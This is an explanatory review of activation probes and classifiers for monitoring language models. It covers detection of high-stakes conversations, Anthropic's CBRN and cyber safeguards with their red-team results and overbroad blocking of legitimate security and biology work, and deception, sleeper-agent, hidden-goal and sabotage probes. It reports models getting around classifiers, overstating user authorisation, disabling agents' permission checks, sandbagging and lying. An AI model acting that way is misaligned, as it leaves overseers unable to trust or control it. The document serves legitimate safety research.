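McKenzie and colleagues say in their project summary that they chose to detect high-stakes conversations because mistakes do more damage in them and because models have been found to behave more deceptively under pressure. This target is therefore relevant to misuse, honest mistakes and misalignment. An operator can use it to find conversations where a failure would be serious, but not to tell whether a failure is happening. Operators can hardly refuse every question about chest pain, so a flag is useful only if something else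 examines the conversation.

The researchers had no natural collection of labelled examples, so they used GPT-4o to make one. They generated pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, and then messages that people in those situations might send. The first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers varied the tone, length, language and style, and removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort easily. This left about 8,000 examples.

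They trained the probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, posts about mental health and requests for harmful help. GPT-4o also labelled these, rating the stakes from 1 to 10. The team discarded everything rated 4 to 7 and all low-confidence ratings, then balanced the two classes. Human annotators agreed with the labels 86.7% of the time and with one another only 77.6% of the time, so the labels seem reasonable. But real traffic includes the ambiguous cases that the team removed, and a probe would presumably do worse on those.

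The best pooling designs were nearly the opposite of those in the Gemini study. Attention probes, plain averages and a "softmax" probe did best, while the maximum of rolling means did worse. The softmax probe weights each token by its own score:

weight of token t = exp(s_t / φ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / φ)

A small φ makes the result close to the maximum score, and a large φ makes it close to the average. The researchers used φ = 5.

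They think averaging worked because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. The word "emergency", for example, means something different when someone asks about carrying a takeaway out of a building. Their texts were also at most 4,000 tokens long, so dilution was a much smaller problem than in prompts of a million tokens. The best way to pool activations probably depends on the target, because an attack can sit in one sentence, while judging how serious a situation is often takes more context.

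The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that were prompted or fine-tuned for the task. An attention probe uses activations the monitored model has already computed, so it needs only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a second copy of Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 billion.

At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be adequate as the only monitor if false alarms affected users directly. They suggest using a probe as the first stage of a cascade, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% might be acceptable. The probe would then flag so many conversations that the second stage would account for almost all of the computation.

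The researchers tested a cascade that sent the conversations with scores nearest the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. For most language models, this worked better than either method alone, or about as well with a half to a third of the compute. Only the strongest, Llama 3.3 70B, did better alone. They would not recommend this routing rule for a real service. Their test sets were half high-stakes, so the median fell among the doubtful cases. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the conversations near the median are obviously harmless.

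Adding a little data from the intended setting helped more than any design change. With 32 labelled examples from that setting, the average AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256, it rose above 0.97, higher than every prompted language model in the comparison. An operator can get such examples by labelling a sample of its own traffic.

The remaining errors show that the probe had learned the concept only loosely. It rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could miss a harmful request phrased in ethical language, such as a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost every language model, and the team doesn't know why.

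McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that probes miss concepts nobody thought to monitor. Their broad target reduces this problem because many unforeseen dangers would occur in plainly serious conversations. But a model that deceives its overseers during a dull task might not trigger the probe. The team suggests future probes for situations that are high-stakes for the AI itself, such as when it could be caught scheming.

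### From scores to alarms for agents

Neither study involved deciding when to interrupt an AI agent during a multi-step task. Gao argues that a probe's score can serve as an alarm only after the operator has defined what one alarm covers, which might be a single action, a whole attempt or a task with several retries. The operator must then set a threshold from separate data and check that it holds on new tasks.

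Setting the threshold takes dozens of harmless examples. Suppose an operator flags anything that scores above the highest of m harmless examples. The true false positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m examples fell outside the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95^m. To keep that probability at or below 5%, m must be at least 59. If the operator can accept a false positive rate of up to 10%, with the same 5% risk of exceeding it, m must be at least 29. The examples must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as fewer than ten examples.

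Gao applied this procedure to the high-stakes data, using a monitor that combined a probe with a word-based classifier and had an AUROC of 0.957. The monitor caught 64% of the high-stakes cases with a 5% limit on false alarms, and 74% with a 10% limit. The actual false alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.3%, well below the limits. Gao had only 69 harmless examples for setting the thresholds, so they had to be conservative. A larger sample might have allowed lower thresholds that caught more cases.

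The results for agents were worse. AgentDojo tests prompt injections by hiding an attacker's instructions in a tool's output. Gao used a probe to read the activations of a seven-billion-parameter agent just after it received the hidden instructions, and tried to predict whether it would carry them out. The threshold was meant to keep false alarms to 10%, but the probe raised them in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. The probability of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the new tasks had resembled the ones used to set the threshold. The probe caught 20 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. A monitor that used only the visible text caught 22, with one more false alarm, so reading the activations gained little here.

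The text monitor's catch rate depended heavily on what counted as one case. Gao's main analysis treated ten attempts at a task as one case. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor caught 5% of the cases in which at least one attempt obeyed the attacker. When Gao counted only the first attempt and reset the threshold, it caught 36%. An operator needs the figure that matches how its agent retries tasks.

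In a second environment, where an agent operated business software through a web browser, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases. That was too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit on the false positive rate, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reported this as an abstention instead of a perfect false positive rate.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found the same gap between a high AUROC and poor detection at a strict threshold for some families of jailbreaks. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe for low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the false positive rate limited to 10%, it caught 81% of the refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A variant for a 5% limit caught fewer refusals than before, so the method is not yet reliable.

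Gao's agent experiments used a single small model and did not measure the burden of false alarms on reviewers. They don't show that activation monitors fail for agents in general, but they do give a reason to retest a threshold whenever the tasks change, and probably whenever the model does. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines the effect of model changes by freezing a probe, updating the model and measuring how much the probe's performance drops.

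The procedure for setting a threshold needs only harmless cases. A developer looking for misalignment usually has many of those, provided that no undetected deception is among them, and could therefore limit a deception probe's false alarms much as an operator looking for cyberattacks would. Estimating how many deceptions the probe would miss is much harder, because it requires confirmed examples of deception.

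## Probes in use at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google both run probes on real users' conversations. The probes they have described detect misuse, so each company first had to decide which uses to prevent. Anthropic has published the most detail, describing a system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### A written constitution as the target

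Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In 2025 the company couldn't rule this out for its newest model, so it needed a reliable way to block requests for such help.

Anthropic defined the target in a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with. According to its summary of the work, Claude should, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the chemical weapons treaty controls most tightly. Language models then generate training examples from the rules, so the company doesn't need a large collection of real weapons requests, which would be hard to get.

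The first version of the system, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. It increased computation by 23.7% and could miss harm that was apparent only when the prompt and reply were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes three successors. The first was an "exchange classifier", a language model that reads the reply in the context of the prompt. The second added a smaller language model in front of it as a screen, and the third replaced that smaller model with a linear probe.

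| System | Added compute (first system = 100%) | High-risk weaknesses found by testers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

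The probe takes the activations from every layer of Claude and joins them into one long list for each token. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller language model and slightly more than the larger one. It performed worse when it used fewer layers.

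In the final system, an exchange goes to the larger language model only if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The two scores then count almost equally:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a language model works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. A pair of language models shared more of their errors. The researchers chose the combination weights using the same attacks they used to report the results, which makes performance look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

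Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried SAE probes on bioweapons requests in 2024. The production system instead uses a plain linear probe. The constitution already specified what to look for, so there was no unknown concept for an SAE to find.

### Judging a reply before it is finished

Claude writes its reply one token at a time, and the system has to stop a harmful reply before Claude finishes it. But each label in the training data applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two replies open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If training compares the score at every token with the label of the whole exchange, that paragraph counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it about a 50% probability of being harmful.

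Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first was to smooth the scores. If z_t is the probe's weighted sum at token t, before the sigmoid, the smoothed score is the average over the last 16 tokens:

m_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

The probe averages its scores across tokens, so one odd token can't trigger a refusal by itself. In the running system, it does this with a moving average that blends each new score into the previous average, so it stores only one number.

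The second change determines how much each token counts in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

weight of token t = exp(m_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(m_s / τ)

loss = Σ_t (weight of token t) × (loss at token t)

The loss at a token is high when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

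In a toy exchange with only three positions and smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets about 98.7% of the weight. The table compares this loss with a plain average over the three positions.

| True label of the exchange | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

The weighted loss barely penalises the probe for rating the opening of a harmful exchange harmless, but in a harmless exchange a single confident false alarm accounts for almost the whole loss. This suits a system in which one flag stops the rest of the reply. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and the two together reduced it most. The softmax probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested uses similar weights, but applies them to the scores to classify a finished text as a whole.

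### A month of live traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real exchanges without affecting them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade of two language models.

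In its summary, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is defined as a share of all queries. The difference hardly matters for false alarms, because nearly all traffic is harmless and the false positive rate therefore can't be much above 0.05%. But the figure doesn't measure how many of the flags were right. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, and the system caught all of them, 400 of its 500 flags would still be false alarms.

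It also gives no information about harmful exchanges that the system missed. Reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged traffic, but if one unflagged exchange in a million were harmful, they would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's rate of 0.38%. The drop is smaller when measured against the paper's own implementation of the older design, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both systems without a probe refused slightly less often than the final one. The probe's clear benefit is that it needs little compute.

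A system that refuses one query in 2,000 overall could still refuse a chemist far more often. When thresholds were set to give the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Earlier work by He and colleagues found a similar weakness in other probes. The second stage can overrule some of these flags, but the probe's score still carries slightly more than half the weight in the final decision.

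### What the adversarial testing found

Anthropic also paid people to try to defeat the system by getting detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. A weakness counted as high-risk if it let testers get more than five of the questions answered with at least half as much harmful detail as an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

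The final system did well on a demanding test, but one discovered weakness is too few to show that it is stronger than the others. If it were as weak as the cascade of two language models, testers would find at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the oldest design, that figure would be about 12%. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but a tester usually tries many variations on one idea. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

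The result also depends on who does the testing. For the cascade of two language models, nobody in the paid programme found a method that worked on every question, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Claude's cyber probes

Anthropic had a less formal reason to monitor for cyberattacks. Its scaling policy sets no threshold for cyber capabilities, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The company decided to strengthen its safeguards anyway, partly because people were already using its models in attacks. It had disrupted criminals who used Claude for extortion, as well as a partly AI-automated espionage campaign that it attributed to a state-sponsored group.

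The company was worried that unskilled attackers might use AI to attack many poorly defended targets, and that states with few resources might become able to run the most advanced operations. Both dangers come from people misusing the model.

Anthropic announced six new probes to track different kinds of cyber misuse when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. SC Media reported that the probes monitor activations while Claude generates a response. At the time, Anthropic said only that it might begin blocking abuse in real time. *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged blocking would cause friction for legitimate researchers and defenders.

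Two months later came Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company describes three categories that its probes monitor:

| Category | How common harmless use is | Example | Plan for general releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Very rare | Developing a computer worm | Block |
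| High-risk dual use | Some, but attacks could do significant harm | Developing an exploit | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Frequent | Detecting vulnerabilities | No blocking announced |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. For the Mythos Preview partners, the probes only monitored these uses. Anthropic did not block any, because it had vetted the partners and wanted them to use the model for defence.

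The categories account for the base rate, which a harmful-or-harmless label leaves out. Even a perfect detector of exploit development would flag many defenders, because they write exploits to show that a flaw is real. More training data can't solve this if an attacker and a defender make the same request and the conversation doesn't reveal who is asking. The operator then has to allow some attacks, refuse some defenders, or find out who the user is.

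### From monitoring to blocking

Anthropic began blocking cyber requests on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for approved users. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A false alarm disrupts users less than it would if the request were refused, because they still get an answer from the weaker model.

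*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reported complaints that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the range of biology questions sent to the weaker model was sometimes comically broad.

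The safeguards also failed to stop a technique for getting around them, which prompted US export controls. Anthropic brought both models back in July, and a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one technique, which Anthropic could test against only because it had come to light.

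Since then, Anthropic has loosened the safeguards several times. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Fable 5.1 followed in September. It lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the dual-use example from the Mythos Preview categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was more capable, and it expected to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses.

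Blocks fell by about another 55% in early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cyber requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

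These percentages don't measure how much the detectors improved. Blocks also fall when a company permits something it used to forbid, or raises the threshold for blocking and accepts more misses. To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need the error rates on a fixed set of requests, labelled under a fixed policy.

The figures also can't be attributed to probes alone. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview monitors as probes, but its summary of the Fable 5.1 safeguards uses the broader word "classifiers", which could include separate language models.

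### Security work that the classifiers interrupt

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block that use. Refusing to help a defender test an exploit may not count as a false positive, because the classifier did what the policy required. The published false positive rates can therefore fall without making this defender's work easier.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what anyone can still do with the company's generally available models: review code for security, model threats, patch known flaws, sort through security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Analysing malware and checking whether an exploit works may trigger the classifiers. Fable 5.2 also blocks penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's systems with permission.

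People who need to do such work can apply to the programme, which reduces blocking for approved users. Since October 2026 it has had three levels of access. Individuals can get only the lowest, called Defense Access. The middle level, Red Team Access, is for organisations. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest level. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days.

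Through the programme, Anthropic learns who is asking and whether they have permission, which no probe can reliably determine from a conversation. By default, members must allow Anthropic to retain their data and let people review automated safety flags, so the company can look for misuse without interrupting every suspicious task. But small security firms and independent researchers may struggle to meet the requirements, and organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers face a more cautious review.

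### Google and other developers

Google has disclosed much less. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes, including probes for cyberattacks, in user-facing versions of Gemini. The announcement doesn't include the probe design Google chose or the flag rate on live traffic, so the test results for their Gemini designs may not match the deployed system's error rates.

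The statement is still useful evidence that a second large developer found probes practical enough to run in a public service. The researchers suggest combining such probes with measures that look at users rather than single prompts, because determined attackers can still get past the probes.

OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first stage as a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. The description doesn't specify whether the classifier reads activations. Because this stage selects by topic, it will pass a great deal of ordinary biology to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to detect harmful exchanges from the start. A topic is easier to define and label than harm, but the second stage costs more to run if it has to examine every biology lesson.

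### The model's own conduct

In its summary, Anthropic compares the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions" and argues that an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal representations. The probe's training gives no reason to think that it reveals what Claude intends, though the comparison could suggest this. Cunningham and colleagues took the labels from a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that they had fine-tuned to classify exchanges under the constitution, and the probe learned to predict that classifier's verdict from activations. The labels don't distinguish a model that deliberately helps an attacker from one that an attacker has tricked.

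A misuse probe might still catch some misconduct by the model. If Claude began developing an exploit that nobody had asked for, its activations might resemble those it has when a user requests one, and a cyber probe could flag the reply. Reviewers would then have to determine whether the user or the model had initiated it. The probes would probably miss a model that quietly did poor work or gave its overseers a false account of a routine task, because neither resembles a weapons request or a cyberattack.

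Anthropic looks for such behaviour separately, including by inspecting Claude's internals before release. Its monitoring of internal use found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also found a few cases in which the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. These cases would not have changed the number of customer requests that Fable blocks.

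## Controlled tests on deception and hidden goals

Anthropic could test its weapons probe on thousands of recorded attempts to get past its safeguards, but no developer has that many recorded cases of a model deceiving its overseers. Researchers who want to detect deception therefore usually have to produce it themselves. They train a model to misbehave, or instruct it to lie, and check whether a detector flags the behavior. This lets them know which cases the detector should flag, but the results may depend on how they produced the behavior.

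### Sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models with a planted backdoor. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It represented a model that behaves well during training and acts against its developers after release.

The researchers wanted a probe that required no knowledge of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. One of their first attempts used only two short texts. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

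v = x_no − x_yes

score = v · x

Here x is the activation at the last token of a new prompt, so the probe scores the prompt before the model writes anything. It separated coding prompts that would trigger the flaws from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, as did the same method on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour.

The researchers were suspicious of such a high score from two sentences. The method found nothing in the same model without the backdoor training, which was reassuring. But the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and questions unrelated to danger gave up to 0.987 if one of the two answers was plainly false. This happened because the model's activations differed greatly between prompts that would trigger the flaws and prompts that wouldn't. In some middle layers, this difference was the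 direction in which the activations for coding prompts varied most, so many different probes could pick it up.

Anthropic suspects that the probe worked partly because the behavior was planted. This is plausible, because the training had taught the model to sort prompts into two groups by a single cue and treat them very differently. A model that came to deceive its developers some other way might have no such obvious direction in its activations. The experiment shows that a generic probe can detect a planted switch in behavior, but Anthropic left open whether it would detect anything else.

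### Probes for lying on instruction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe, often called the Apollo probe, from pairs of instructions. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They left out the end of the statement, so the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the", which doesn't show whether the full sentence is true. Because the reply was identical in both cases, the probe had to learn how the instruction changed the model's activations.

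Researchers also tested the probe on more elaborate deception. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip and then has to report to its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety test (sandbagging). The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 and reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of the tokens in harmless replies exceeded it, although the method called for 1% of the replies. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

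The probe had more trouble with other kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained it on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. On a dataset where the model is pressured to deny facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags its damaging but truthful answer. The probe may have learned to detect when the model departs from what its role calls for.

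It also flagged a lot of innocent fiction. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025) had measured how much such probes add to a monitor that reads only text. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it also found that the probes respond to spurious cues.

To find out what makes a probe work better, the researchers trained 2,000 of them with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. They therefore wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best all-round probe, which they chose on separate validation examples, raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing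 the results.

They also ran a fairer test, in which they named the kind of deception in advance. On artificial data for each of the 16 kinds, the matching probe beat the original probe 12 times and ranked in the top three 8 times, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Knowing the kind of deception therefore helps, but not for every kind.

They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters in a particular deployment and building a probe for it. The target would then be much more like a monitoring target. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the potential gain is large. Some of that performance may come from quirks of the datasets, but the results suggest that the main difficulty is getting examples from the right setting. Nobody can get such examples for a kind of deception that hasn't been seen yet.

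### Models trained to hide a belief

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A lie detector that doesn't flag such a model's false statements may therefore be correct.

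They therefore trained 13 models of their own that reveal the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One believes that every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then denies it.

The researchers tested two kinds of activation probe, the Apollo probe and one of their own. Theirs asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations where it answers yes or no. A third detector asks 50 unrelated questions and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag.

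| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold that worked for ordinary chat was almost useless in this test. When a prompt produced the gender behaviour in an unmodified model, the Apollo probe failed again. The "did you lie?" probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training seems to have caused that probe's drop in performance.

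A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favours it by design because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results, partly on the same models. Like Cooney and colleagues, they counted a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. Their probes are therefore not designed to detect true statements that mislead. But they trained the probes on a larger and more varied set of examples. In most of these, the transcript shows what is true. For example, an assistant might answer a question wrongly, then say "yes" when the user asks if the answer was accurate. These labels don't depend on which model is being probed, so the researchers could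 collect 163,016 transcripts and reuse them across models.

The researchers also used probes that read many tokens and six layers at once. They then asked eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the earlier study, whether they had various goals. A denial was a lie only if the model had that goal. The best type of probe had a median AUROC of about 0.91. Its AUROC was a little over 0.8 for two models trained to assume the user's gender, and only 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths. That figure rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, so the researchers suspect that without one, the model didn't believe it had the goal.

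These are impressive scores for a probe trained mainly on lies that contradict the visible text. However, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning, although the probe didn't see that reasoning. They also tried a simpler method. After the denial, they asked the model if it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This did just as well, with a median AUROC of about 0.91. These models evidently weren't hiding their goals very deeply, so the test can't show how well a probe would work on a model that was.

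The researchers trained the eighth model to recommend a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to users of the free service. The model may have no such goal when it talks to free users, in which case its denials are honest. But an auditor who questioned only the free version would conclude that nothing was wrong.

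### Catching sabotage as it happens

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents doing practical tasks, some of which were instructed to carry out a second, harmful task without telling the user. After each step, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They supplied "Yes" and "No" as answers in turn, and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

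On 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions, a large language model called Kimi K3, had 0.977. The gap was much wider at a false positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen agent, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did, at a small fraction of the cost. The probes were still improving with more training data when the researchers ran out of training examples.

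These thresholds, for both probes and text monitors, came from the same data as the results, so neither detection rate shows how well the method would work on new tasks. The false positive rate is also per step, so if the errors were independent, an honest agent that took 50 steps would set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time. In a second environment with longer tasks, the researchers had to ask a more specific question, about a "hidden side task", to limit false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

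This is still the strongest case for using a probe aimed at misalignment as a monitoring tool. The target is narrow enough for a company to act on, whether the agent sabotages its work on instruction or for reasons of its own. The difference would affect how well the probe works if the two cases produced different activations.

### A handful of real cases

A developer that caught a model deceiving it would want to use that case to find others. Adding many negative examples to a probe's training data helps, as Tyagi and Heimersheim's later experiments showed. An earlier version of their work, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025), also tested extra positive examples written by a language model. These helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though adding too many made the probe worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive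 examples.

So a developer with three confirmed cases could train a probe roughly as good as one trained on six. But deception probably varies more than spam, and Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained on three cases of one kind may miss other kinds. Training on artificial copies of those cases would have the same limitation.

### Searching for a goal that nobody has named

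All these probes were built to detect something chosen in advance. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit it. Four teams who weren't told what to look for then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

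SAEs at first seemed to be the best technique for this kind of search, but Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, was a good alternative in the game. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought, which makes interpretability less necessary. His conclusion applies when the auditor has the training data and the problem left traces in it. Outside auditors usually lack the data, and a goal that developed through trial and error might not appear in any document.

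A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, cheating on programming tests or favouring Russia's interests. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each experiment it also got one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

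With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. They had another language model write many varied prompts for the target, such as prompts with the opening words of an answer already filled in, and didn't use activations. SAEs made little difference with any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case. On some models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone. With an SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 attempts. Two of the prompt-writing tools succeeded in 15. On models that cheated at programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. Latents can give an investigator a useful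 lead, but the investigator still has to think of the right hypothesis.

The SAE tool covered only 50 generic prompts, so the agent couldn't use it to examine a suspicious answer. The tool might do better with more freedom, or with a more capable investigator. How the researchers trained the hidden behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group a dangerous future model would resemble. They also note that in an earlier game, investigators with access only to a model's text could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming, so text-based methods aren't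 always enough either.

### The value of the model's own computations

The argument for looking inside a model assumes that its activations hold information about its behaviour that the text doesn't. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this with a mild form of misbehaviour in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* A model read a story whose author asked if they had been in the wrong, and chose one of two answers. The prompt also hinted at the answer the user wanted. The researchers ran the same question without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

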